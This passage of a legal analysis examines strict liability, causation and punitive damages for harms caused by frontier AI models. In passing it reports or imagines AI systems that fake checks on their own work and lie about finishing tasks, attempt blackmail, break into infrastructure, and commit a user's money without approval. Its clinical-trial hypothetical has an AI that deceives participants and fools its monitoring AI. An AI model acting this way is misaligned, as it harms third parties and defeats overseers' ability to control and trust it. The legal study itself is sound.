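Weil discusses training and deployment together, but a court would look at what the developer was doing when the harm happened. Ramakrishnan's description of how companies build and release models makes it possible to consider four activities separately.

Training most closely resembles *Rylands*, because the company builds something on its own premises that harms outsiders only if it gets out. A thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or the model could break out of the company's test environment. Training a frontier model is also uncommon, because very few companies can afford it. It is harder to say whether good security and isolation would remove most of the risk. Theft also complicates the case for strict liability, because in *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), which Ramakrishnan cites, North Carolina's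 Supreme Court said that someone who possesses a legal but dangerous object is not automatically liable when another person takes it and commits a crime.

Developers also use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up AI research and to test other models. Some developers have reported that models got around constraints, faked checks on their own work and lied about whether they had finished a task. Ramakrishnan describes more alarming behaviour in experiments, including blackmail, but notes that researchers dispute what those experiments mean. Strict liability fits internal use fairly well because the company both makes and uses the model, so it cannot blame a customer, and nobody outside the company has access to the unreleased version. A plaintiff would still have to show a highly significant risk of physical harm, and evidence that models faked checks falls well short of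 showing that.

When a developer sells access to a model, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, verify customers' identities, block accounts and correct faults after release. Ramakrishnan calls these protections "decidedly imperfect" but substantial. The more effective they are, the more the activity resembles using Posner's tank car, which was safe if people looked after it.

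Publishing the weights gives up that control. Anyone can download the model and, with modest technical skill, remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall or repair the downloaded copies, so it must take all its care before release, when it may not yet know everything the model can do. This makes publication the strongest candidate for an activity that leaves a serious risk even after reasonable care. But a court might decide that reasonable care required keeping the weights private, in which case the developer was negligent and the plaintiff would not need strict liability.

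Courts could reach different answers for the four activities, just as they treat making dynamite and setting it off separately. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) likewise argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm need different liability rules.

### Sellers and users

Most of the danger from selling access to a model or publishing its weights comes from what other people do with it. Ramakrishnan argues that this is a serious obstacle, because courts have generally refused to apply the abnormally dangerous activity doctrine to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a suit against a gun maker, the Oregon Supreme Court said that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. The Third Restatement's commentary likewise says that improper use of guns is dangerous, not their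 sale.

The tank car case supports the same conclusion. American Cyanamid shipped the chemical, but railroads carried it. Henson lists cases in which courts did impose strict liability, including one about pumping propane from a truck into a storage tank and one about flying a balloon. In both, the defendant carried out the dangerous operation.

The balloon case also shows that a defendant can sometimes be liable for what other people do. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and called for help, and a crowd broke in and trampled the crops. The court made him pay for the crowd's damage as well as his own. But he had attracted the crowd himself, and most of them meant no harm, so the case is very different from one in which a criminal deliberately uses a model to attack strangers.

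Selling access to a model also differs from selling a gun, because a gun maker has no part in firing the gun, while an AI developer's computers carry out every request and the developer can refuse any of them. A court could reasonably say that such a developer is running a dangerous operation for its customers. The argument does not work for published weights, because the developer has no part in what happens after people download them.

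The objection also does not apply when nobody misuses the model. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to reduce its electricity bill, and the agent breaks into the controls of a power station. The company has not used the agent improperly, so the danger seems to come from the technology itself. Under the user-seller distinction, strict liability could therefore still apply to such accidents, but it would be hard to establish for deliberate misuse.

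Plaintiffs in many hacking cases would also struggle to show physical harm, meaning injury or property damage, which is what the doctrine covers. The July breaches seem to have involved only data. Porcaro acknowledges that strict liability does not usually cover stolen data or financial losses, though he can imagine courts extending it, especially where a cyberattack also does physical harm. The doctrine would apply more easily to an attack that shut down a hospital's equipment and killed patients.

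### When dangerous capabilities become common

Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous, however risky it is. Ramakrishnan expects this rule to be a growing problem for strict liability as more developers, including some outside the United States, learn to build models with dangerous capabilities. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that the company's new model with powerful hacking abilities was "not a special model", and that Chinese models anyone can download would have the same abilities within a year and a half.

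Whether this defeats strict liability depends on how a court describes the activity. Running a model that can find serious software flaws may soon be common, but training one of the most capable models in the world will remain rare, because the best models will have improved by the time other developers catch up. The Second Restatement's commentary supports the narrower description, training. It treats work with high explosives as uncommon because few people do it, even though everyone uses the roads and tunnels that result. By that standard, training would still be uncommon if fifty companies did it. Weil therefore seems right about training, and his caveat about current technology would matter only if training became far cheaper.

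It is more doubtful that selling access to a model is abnormally dangerous, because the category excludes activities in common usage. The Third Restatement's commentary treats gas mains and electric wires as being in common usage because they reach most homes, even where a single company runs them. Shavell lists natural gas transmission among the dangerous activities that escape strict liability for this reason. A chatbot that people use every day at home and at work may also count as being in common usage.

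The Third Restatement's drafters explain the requirement by saying that people tend to accept familiar risks and fear new ones, and that the law should respect this. Henson replies that people cannot accept a risk they do not know they are running, and cites a survey in which only 30% of Americans could identify all six examples of everyday AI. Another explanation is that common risks are often mutual. Drivers endanger one another, and all of them benefit from driving. The risk from frontier AI is much less mutual, since a few companies create it for everyone else. Someone can use a chatbot every day without exposing its developer to comparable danger.

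Shavell would abolish the requirement that an abnormally dangerous activity be uncommon, because it protects common activities no matter how dangerous they are. Aviation shows that American law has not always insisted on this requirement. The Second Restatement made aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground even though flying was common, partly because people below cannot protect themselves and partly because aviation was not yet considered safe enough for ordinary negligence rules. Not all courts agreed, and in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987) Washington's Supreme Court chose negligence instead. If AI followed the same course, strict liability might last only until the technology seemed safe or familiar enough for negligence rules.

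### A rule for dangerous capabilities only

Some of these problems come from applying one label to everything a general-purpose model can do. A narrower rule, which Ramakrishnan attributes to Weil and Henson, would make developers strictly liable only for harm that results from an abnormally dangerous capability, and leave other harm to negligence law. The doctrine already limits liability to the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous, so the rule would be a smaller change than it might seem. Four examples from Ramakrishnan's article show how it would work.

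In the simplest case, a model makes it much easier to send large numbers of e-mails, and a criminal uses it to spread malicious software to more computers. The model has contributed to the harm, but sending e-mail efficiently is an ordinary and useful ability, so the developer would not be strictly liable under the narrow rule. If the developer had ignored clear signs of what the criminal was doing, the victims could still sue for negligence.

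Another model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. Here too the ability is ordinary, and a human teacher would not be liable for giving the same lessons. The answer might change if the lessons moved from writing programs to defeating a particular bank's security, but there is no obvious point at which teaching someone to code becomes teaching them to attack.

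At the other extreme, Ramakrishnan accepts that a model's ability to design or make a new pathogen without human help could plausibly count as abnormally dangerous. The possible harm is enormous, the victims can do little to protect themselves, and few people have a legitimate reason to create a new pathogen. But a model with this ability could probably also provide a great deal of biological knowledge that vaccine researchers need, so a court would have to separate the dangerous ability from that knowledge.

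Finding software flaws is the hardest example. Ramakrishnan compares three abilities: carrying out a long attack on critical infrastructure without human help, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and finding them in simple code. Such an attack could kill thousands of people or do billions of dollars of damage, so the first ability looks like a good candidate for strict liability. But attackers and defenders both have to find flaws before they can exploit or repair them. Anthropic has reported that one of its models found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Whether that makes people safer depends largely on whether defenders can repair the flaws before attackers use them.

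Ramakrishnan concludes that courts could draw the line only by making the kinds of judgments they make more openly in negligence cases. He is partly right, but he distinguishes the three hacking abilities by how much risk each creates, and a court can assess risk without asking what an activity is worth. A court can make a blasting company pay for a neighbour's broken windows without deciding whether the tunnel was worth digging. Similarly, it could call pathogen design abnormally dangerous without estimating its value to medicine.

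The dangers of flaw-finding are harder to separate from its benefits. If a model enables ten attacks and prevents thirty, it reduces the number of attacks by twenty, and a court that counted only the ten would misstate the danger. To decide whether the ability is dangerous overall, the court has to consider at least its security benefits. It could still ignore benefits unrelated to safety, such as revenue from selling the model, whereas a court deciding negligence would count the full social value of releasing it.

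The word "reasonable" also means that courts must still do some weighing. To determine how much risk remains after reasonable care, a court must decide what care is reasonable, which is the central question in a negligence case. Strict liability saves effort because the court can answer that question once for the whole activity. After courts have recognised blasting as abnormally dangerous, the next victim does not have to argue about how carefully the company placed its charges. Strict liability may save less effort for AI, because new safeguards and rival models could change the answer within months.

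A narrow rule would therefore be easiest to defend for abilities such as designing pathogens, where the danger is extreme and most legitimate users don't need the ability. For hacking, courts would probably need to keep reassessing whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Ramakrishnan adds that once powerful hacking models are widespread, publishing another one might help defenders more than attackers, and a rule that ignored this could discourage a useful release.

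### What a legislature can declare

A state legislature could avoid most of these difficulties. It can act before anyone is hurt, and it does not have to base its decision on cases about reservoirs and tank cars. Ramakrishnan accepts that legislatures are free to make developers strictly liable for certain AI capabilities, even where courts would struggle to do so under existing doctrine. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, for example, declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous.

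A statute could cover common activities as well as rare ones, companies that release a model as well as those that use it, and financial losses that the traditional doctrine leaves out. Congress has already changed the ordinary rules for nuclear power. According to Henson, federal law requires operators to give up their usual defences in the most serious accidents, so victims need to prove only causation and damage.

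Legislators can also set thresholds that would look arbitrary in a judicial opinion. A court would struggle to explain why strict liability should begin at a particular amount of computing power or number of deaths, but a legislature can choose a number for convenience, as it does with speed limits, and change it later. That would answer much of Ramakrishnan's concern about vague boundaries, although a clear threshold can still be in the wrong place. One based on computing power, for instance, could miss a small model that is unusually good at biology.

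Declaring an activity abnormally dangerous does not change how dangerous it is, and a legislature would still have to consider whether the rule would discourage valuable uses of AI. To win a lawsuit, a victim would still have to prove that the developer's model had caused the harm.

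## Proving that an AI model caused the harm

Suppose criminals break into a power company's computers and black out a city, and patients die when hospital equipment stops. Police discover that the criminals had help from an AI model. If the families sue the developer, the case could raise four separate questions:

- *Identification*: whose model did the criminals use?
- *But-for causation*: would the attack have failed without the model?
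- *Tortious-aspect causation*: if the developer was careless, did the careless part of its conduct make the difference?
- *Proximate cause*: is the developer's part in the harm direct enough for the law to hold it responsible, even though criminals carried out the attack?

Tortious-aspect causation matters only in a negligence case. The other three questions arise under strict liability too.

### A model that helps a little

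Plaintiffs have to prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, which Lawfare explains as a likelihood of more than 50%. This standard works badly when a model modestly increases an existing danger.

If 1,000 groups of criminals attempt the same kind of attack, and a model raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, then 30 attacks succeed instead of 20. The model makes the difference in 10 of those 30. If nothing distinguishes one attack from another, the chance that the model made the difference in any particular successful attack is one third. Every victim who sues will lose, even though 10 of the attacks would have failed without the model.

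If *p* is the chance of success without the model and *q* the chance with it, the probability that a successful attack would have failed without the model is (*q* − *p*) / *q*. This is above one half only if *q* is more than twice *p*, so a victim can prove causation by statistics alone only if the model more than doubled the risk. In 1995 a federal appeals court used the same arithmetic in a suit over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and required the families to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

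Under proportional liability, the developer would instead pay each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that the harm would not have happened without its model. The table compares the two rules for 1,000 attempted attacks, assuming that 2% would succeed without the model and that each success causes $90 million of harm.

| Success rate with the model | Successful attacks | Attacks due to the model | Harm due to the model | Damages under the ordinary rule | Damages under proportional liability |
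|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 10 | $0.9 billion | $0 | $0.9 billion |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | $1.8 billion | $0 | $1.8 billion |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | $2.7 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 8% | 80 | 60 | $5.4 billion | $7.2 billion | $5.4 billion |

Under the ordinary rule, the developer pays nothing until the model has more than doubled the risk, and then pays for every attack, including the 20 that would have succeeded anyway. A developer would save nothing in damages by reducing the risk from 4% to 3%, but would save $4.5 billion by reducing it from 5% to 4%. Under proportional liability, the developer always pays for the harm the model adds. This also works for a single catastrophe, because a developer with a 3% chance of having to pay one third of the loss expects to pay 1% of it, matching the one percentage point of risk that the model added.

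American courts already use a version of this rule in medicine. In many states, a patient whose doctor's mistake reduced an already poor chance of survival can recover damages for the lost chance. Courts have been reluctant to extend the rule further, partly because every victim would get the wrong amount. In the first row of the table, the victims of ten attacks would get a third of what the developer owes them, and the victims of the other twenty would get money for harm the model did not cause.

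Someone would also have to estimate the two probabilities. Some developers run trials that compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Lawyers could use the results, but that prospect might make developers less willing to run the trials.

Evidence about the particular attack can matter more than these averages. If the criminals had failed four times before they used the model, and there are records of the model giving them the step they had been missing, a jury could reasonably find that the attack would have failed without it. If they used the model only to correct the spelling in their e-mails, the chance that the attack would have failed without it is well below one third.

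A harder problem is deciding what "without the model" means when several developers sell similar ones. The developer could argue that the criminals would have carried out the same attack with a rival's model. Every developer could say the same, so the families might lose against all of them. Courts make an exception to the but-for test when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, and they hold both fire-setters liable. This case is different because the rival's model wasn't used in the attack, while both fires reached the house.

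A court could still reject the argument, as it would reject a gunman's defence that another gunman had been waiting round the corner. The comparison is weaker for a company that only helped someone else cause the harm. If dangerous capabilities become as widespread as Ramakrishnan expects, developers will have more reason to try this defence, which would still be available under strict liability.

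### Whether carelessness made the difference

A victim can prove that the developer was careless and that the model caused the harm, and still lose a negligence case, because negligence requires that the carelessness itself caused the harm. Suppose that 2% of attacks would succeed without a model and 4% with a model that has proper safeguards. The developer carelessly leaves the safeguards out, and 6% succeed. The chance that a successful attack would have failed without the model is four in six, so the model passes the but-for test as a cause of the harm. The chance that the attack would have failed with proper safeguards is only two in six, so the victim loses a negligence case but wins a strict liability case.

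Weil's argument relies on this difference. Ramakrishnan explains it with an example in which a model gives someone advice that leads to a physical injury, and the developer had skipped some safety tests. The victim would have to prove that the tests would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed the model or kept it off the market. This may be impossible because nobody can trace the advice through the model's inner workings.

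In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil says that a victim might still succeed if the company skipped a standard precaution that its competitors took. He expects most cases to be harder. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user could not have detected the theft, and the victims may be unable to name any precaution by the developer that would have prevented it.

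Opacity may be less of an obstacle than Weil suggests. Ramakrishnan points out that courts judge carmakers by their policies and their cars' overall fatality rates, and decide cases about human error without understanding the brain. AI failures are in one way easier to investigate than human errors, because experts could give a model the same request thousands of times, with and without a safeguard, and count the failures.

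But they would need the version that caused the harm, and Corporate Compliance Insights warns that updates and retraining can make that version difficult to identify. Rerunning the model also cannot show how a developer would have responded to a test result that the developer never saw.

Ramakrishnan's main reply is that courts often require less proof of causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a Navy hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her lawyers had to show that the overdose, and not just the drug, caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

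Courts have been lenient about proof of causation in other settings too. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have followed a proper warning (the "heeding presumption"). In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had gone overboard, perhaps more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages.

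This leniency is easier in practice because juries usually give a single verdict on the whole case, without separating carelessness from causation. If victims no longer had to prove carelessness, judges might have less reason to be generous about causation and might dismiss more claims before a jury heard them. Strict liability could then leave some victims of careless developers worse off. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this is speculative and thinks judges might equally keep considering carelessness without admitting it.

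His precedents support this worry less than they first appear to. The cases of the overdose, the missing warning and the abandoned search all raised the question of whether the carelessness made a difference. A victim suing under strict liability would not have to prove that it did, so would not need leniency on that point.

The worry is more serious for but-for causation. Ramakrishnan's example is a cyberattack in which limited evidence suggests that a model may have enabled the criminal to do something he could not otherwise have done. The victims would need help proving causation under either rule.

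Victims could usually get leniency on causation by claiming both negligence and strict liability in the same suit. If the developer had been careless, their lawyers could prove it and ask for the usual leniency. If the developer had been careful, the negligence claim would have failed anyway. Victims would therefore lose the benefit mainly if a statute replaced negligence claims altogether, or if their lawyers stopped looking for evidence of carelessness because they no longer had to.

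### When criminals carry out the attack

A developer sued over the blackout will probably blame the criminals. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will argue that users who "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, break the chain of causation between the developer and the harm.

In a negligence case, the argument that a user's crime broke the chain of causation is fairly weak, because courts tend to excuse only misuse that a developer could not have foreseen, and testing for jailbreaking suggests that developers foresee it. But a developer that had carried out all the standard tests and training may not need the argument, because it could show that it took reasonable care. Weil thinks it would probably not be liable for an internet scam by someone who jailbroke its model, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.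 Under strict liability, reasonable care would not be a defence, so the outcome would depend much more on whether the crime broke the chain of causation.

Courts disagree about who is liable when a crime involving an abnormally dangerous activity causes harm. North Carolina's decision in *Bridges* favours people whose dangerous objects are stolen. But in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), where thieves blew up a store of explosives to hide what they had stolen, Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the explosives strictly liable. It reasoned that thieves setting off explosives was one of the dangers that made storing them so hazardous.

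By the same reasoning, a developer could be strictly liable if criminals stole a model's weights and used them in exactly the kind of attack that made the model dangerous. The case helps victims less when the developer sold the criminals access in the ordinary way, because of the distinction between sellers and users.

One compromise is to follow the liability rule for nuclear power. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators failed to take adequate security measures. The paper recommends holding AI companies responsible for misuse in a similar way. However, courts would then have to judge whether a company's security was adequate, which brings back much of the inquiry into care that strict liability would avoid.

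Jurors' instincts may also matter a lot. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) observes that legal decisions about causation often rest on everyday common sense. Some jurors will see the hacker as the real cause of a blackout, whatever the judge tells them about foreseeability.

Parties can dispute proximate cause even when no criminal is involved. A paper by Lior, summarized on Oxford Law Blogs (2024), separates misuse from two kinds of accident. Damage from a simple malfunction is easy to foresee. If a model instead pursues a goal that nobody gave it, whether the damage was foreseeable depends on how generally the court describes the event, since developers can foresee such failures only in general terms.

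In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that the general description helps to show that developers owe a duty of care, but says a court cannot use it to decide how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user.

Some contributions to a harm are too remote for liability under any of these approaches. Weil accepts that Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists modified a model Meta had published and used it to build a biological weapon. But suppose Chinese companies learn from the published model and start catching up, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases a dangerous model. Meta would have increased the risk, but Weil thinks no court would hold it liable for the harm OpenAI's model caused.

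### Logs and published weights

A developer that sells access to a model can record every request and answer. These logs are often the best evidence in a case, because they can show whose model a criminal used, what the criminal asked for, and how much the answers helped. They can also support the developer's defense. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had pointed Adam Raine towards help more than 100 times, a number that could only have come from records of his conversations.

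Logs become more important when an AI agent takes many steps without supervision. Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A log would show that the agent chose the sponsorship as a way of getting him to Davos, and whether it asked for his approval. Yao wants courts to use such records to find the step at which the agent departed from the task its user had authorised.

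A developer that expects to be sued may prefer not to have such records. Yao proposes requiring developers, or the firms that deploy their models, to keep tamper-evident records of requests, actions and approvals. If the records are missing, the court could assume that they would have counted against the party that controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to that party.

Victims may also have to deal with several companies, such as one that trained the model, another that adapted it and a third that sold the result. Weil told Filan that victims might be able to sue all three. He said that in most states, they could collect the full amount from any firm found liable, and that firm could then recover shares from the others. In the remaining states, each firm would pay only its own share, so if one went bankrupt, victims would lose that firm's share.

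None of this helps much when a developer publishes a model's weights. Criminals can run the model on their own machines and delete any records. Police might find a copy on a seized computer, but often nothing will connect the attack to a particular model. Yao's rule about missing logs would not help either, unless a court treated publishing the weights as a decision not to keep logs.

Ramakrishnan warns that this gives developers a reason to choose the more dangerous kind of release. Suppose that an attack would do $1 billion of harm. If the developer sells access, there is a 1% chance of an attack, and the victims would have an 80% chance of proving that its model was responsible. If it publishes the weights, the chance of an attack rises to 3%, but the victims' chance of proving their case falls to 20%. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $8 million if it sells access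 and $6 million if it publishes the weights, even though publishing triples the expected harm from $10 million to $30 million.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence provides a counterweight, because a jury may decide that publishing was careless. He is right in this example, where a developer that sold access with reasonable care would expect to owe nothing, while one that carelessly published would still expect to pay up to $6 million. But if juries thought that publishing was reasonable, perhaps because many respectable companies did it, the developer would expect to pay nothing either way, and negligence would not discourage publishing. Negligence also cannot help victims who don't know whose model harmed them.

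### Dividing the bill by market share

Courts have occasionally let victims sue without identifying the company that hurt them. The best-known example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California Supreme Court case about DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. Around 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and most daughters could not find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills the daughter's mother took.

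Dividing liability by market share was fair for the pills because they were interchangeable. A company that sold a tenth of them had probably caused about a tenth of the cancers. AI models differ in what they can do and in how well they resist misuse, and criminals will look for the ones that help them most. Suppose a developer with strong safeguards has 60% of all users but provides only 10% of the help that criminals get. If the victims of a $1 billion attack could not identify the model, a market-share rule would charge this developer $600 million, although its share of the risk would justify only $100 million. A careless rival with few ordinary customers would pay very little. The rule would therefore discourage developers from building safeguards, which defeats a purpose of liability.

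A court could instead divide the damages according to the risk from each model, but that would require good estimates of how often each one had helped criminals. The exception in *Sindell* for companies that can prove they did not cause the harm might work better. A developer that sells access could search its logs to try to show that nobody had used its model for the attack. A developer that publishes weights would have no logs to search, so developers of that kind would pay more of the damages. The exception would give developers a reason to keep records, whereas ordinary rules of proof give them a reason not to. It would work imperfectly, since criminals can disguise their requests or spread them over many accounts.

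Asbestos may be a closer parallel than DES. Many workers with cancer had breathed in fibres from several companies' products, and nobody could say which had caused the disease. Ramakrishnan notes that a strict but-for test would have made it very hard for them to win against any manufacturer, and that courts relaxed the test substantially, though not always openly. Criminals might likewise use one model to find a flaw in the power company's software and another to write the code that exploits it. Both developers would have contributed to the harm, and a court could follow the asbestos cases without having to treat their models as interchangeable.

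The asbestos cases also complicate Ramakrishnan's claim that leniency depends on carelessness, because victims often sued the manufacturers under strict products liability rather than negligence. But they still had to show that the products were defective, usually because the companies had not warned about the danger, so the courts were being lenient towards people who had proved some wrongdoing.

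### The European Union's rules on proof

Legislatures can change the rules of proof, and the European Union has done so for products. Its Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring their national laws into line. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which American courts have not yet settled.

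Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. They do have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, so they face something close to tortious-aspect causation. The directive makes this easier in three ways:

- *Disclosure*: if a victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
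- *Typical harm*: if the product was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
- *Excessive difficulty*: if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court must then presume it.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else's act also contributed to the damage. This rule should weaken the argument that a hacker broke the chain of causation.

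The disclosure rule would add less in the United States, where plaintiffs can already demand internal documents once their case survives a motion to dismiss. The presumptions would be a bigger change. They could help someone injured by a model's bad advice, because the court might presume the connection that Weil thinks victims won't be able to prove.

The directive is less useful for catastrophes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. After the blackout, the patients' families might have a claim, but the power company would not. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so the directive may not cover some published model weights. Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence could cover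 many of the unpredictable failures for which Weil wants strict liability.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sued for negligence. If a victim proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output, but the victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

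The European Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. AI Standard of Care reports that the Commission confirmed the withdrawal that October. Victims who base their claims on carelessness must therefore rely on each country's ordinary law, often with the help of expensive experts.

Neither directive would have solved the problem of the model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 3%. A presumption of causation determines who loses when nobody knows what happened, but the developer can rebut it by showing that the attack would probably have succeeded anyway. In that example, the odds are two to one that it would have. The developer would have to pay only under proportional liability or if there were evidence about the particular attack.

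## Punitive damages for accidents that could have been catastrophes

Even victims who can prove that a model hurt them cannot collect more than the developer and its insurers are able to pay. Weil's argument for charging developers before a catastrophe happens has three steps:

1. Nobody could collect damages for the worst harms.
2. The threat of those damages therefore gives developers too little reason to prevent such harms.
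3. Courts should therefore charge developers for the risk in smaller cases that reveal it.

The first step covers situations in which everyone is dead, the courts have stopped working, or the damages are more than anyone could pay. Weil told Filan in 2024 that, as he understood it, the largest insurance policies covered around $10 billion. That would pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, roughly the value that American regulators put on a life. Under his proposal, ordinary compensation would deal with harm below a threshold, and punitive damages with the risk of harm above it. His paper set the threshold much higher than $10 billion, at $1 trillion, but in practice he would start with a low one and let a developer raise it by showing that it could buy more insurance.

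A developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so it may skip a safeguard whose benefits to society would exceed its cost.

### The clinical trial

Weil illustrates the third step with a hypothetical case. A company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug, and the system cannot find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and pressures people into joining, hides this from the humans in charge, and fools a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

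Weil considers this a near miss because the system did something its operators did not want and concealed it from them. The system was only trying to complete one trial, but one with larger goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage. The people who released this system could not have been sure which kind it was.

Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000 in compensation.

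The punitive award is 200 times the compensation, a ratio that may be unconstitutional. The award is so large because it is based on the danger to everybody else, which doesn't depend on how badly the participants were injured.

### Harm that escapes liability

In *Punitive Damages*, the economists Polinsky and Shavell (1998) proposed using punitive damages to deter people who might otherwise escape liability. Their argument does not depend on how badly the defendant behaved.

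Suppose a factory secretly dumps waste into a river, doing $1 million of harm each time, and the victims trace the waste to the factory only 25% of the time. If the court orders the factory to pay $1 million each time it is caught, the factory expects to pay $250,000 per dumping. To correct this, the court should divide the harm by the chance of liability. The factory would then pay $4 million when caught ($1 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages), and its expected payment would equal the harm.

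Weil also aims to make the developer's expected payments equal the harm it can expect to cause. But in the factory case, the multiplier makes up for lawsuits that other injured victims never brought. In the clinical trial, the court would charge the company for a catastrophe that did not happen. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an unprecedented use of punitive damages.

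### How large the award must be

Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning also shows that Weil's $2 billion may be too small. The derivation that follows is this report's own, not Weil's.

Let *U* be the expected uninsurable harm from a release, and *w* the chance that the release leads to a near-miss case that the victims win. If the court awards punitive damages of *D* in that case, the developer expects to pay *w* × *D*. This equals *U* only if

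*D* = *U* / *w*

For a case to succeed, a small accident has to happen before any catastrophe does, and the victims have to find out what caused the accident and win in court. If the chance of the accident is 25% and the victims would then have a 40% chance of winning, *w* is 10%. The table uses the $2 billion of expected harm from Weil's example.

| Chance of a successful near-miss case | Award needed | Developer's expected payment if the court awards only $2 billion |
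|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $200 million |
| 1% | $200 billion | $20 million |

Weil's figure is correct only in the first row, where the developer is certain to face such a case and lose. If the chance is 10%, the award has to be $20 billion, or $200 million for each participant. That is twice the insurance limit Weil mentioned, and a smaller developer could not pay it, which is the same problem the punitive award was meant to solve.

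Weil's own formula allows for this, but his way of applying it does not. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives each plaintiff's punitive damages as

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

Here *N* is the expected uninsurable harm, *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm the developer could have expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is connected to the catastrophe and equals 1 if all the injuries are alike.

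Suppose the trial had a 10% chance of going wrong and producing a successful lawsuit. The expected compensable harm is then 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each participant gets $2 billion × $100,000 / $1 million, or $200 million, so the total is $20 billion, as in the table. But Weil also suggests that courts could measure *C*<sub>T</sub> by the harm the system actually did, since the developer would probably withdraw it after the accident. That raises *C*<sub>T</sub> to $10 million and lowers the total to $2 billion. In this example, the shortcut undercharges the developer by a factor of ten because it treats the accident as if it had been certain.

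The same reasoning limits how large a catastrophe the scheme can deal with. If the developer and its insurers can pay at most *M*, the expected payment cannot exceed *w* × *M*. A catastrophe with probability *p* and size *H* adds *p* × *H* of expected harm, so the developer pays for the whole risk only if *H* is no more than (*w* / *p*) × *M*. Weil gives an equivalent rule of thumb. If there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable one, but ten warnings per catastrophe would probably be too few for the most extreme risks.

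In the clinical trial example, a 0.2% chance of catastrophe means 500 near misses for each catastrophe. If every near miss leads to a successful lawsuit and $10 billion is available to pay each award, the scheme could cover harms of up to $5 trillion. If the chance of a successful lawsuit is only 10%, it could cover up to $500 billion, half the harm from the catastrophe in the example.

The risk of human extinction is much harder to cover. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, not counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is therefore an expected loss of $80 billion. A developer that can pay at most $10 billion could not cover that, even if a near-miss case were certain to come first.

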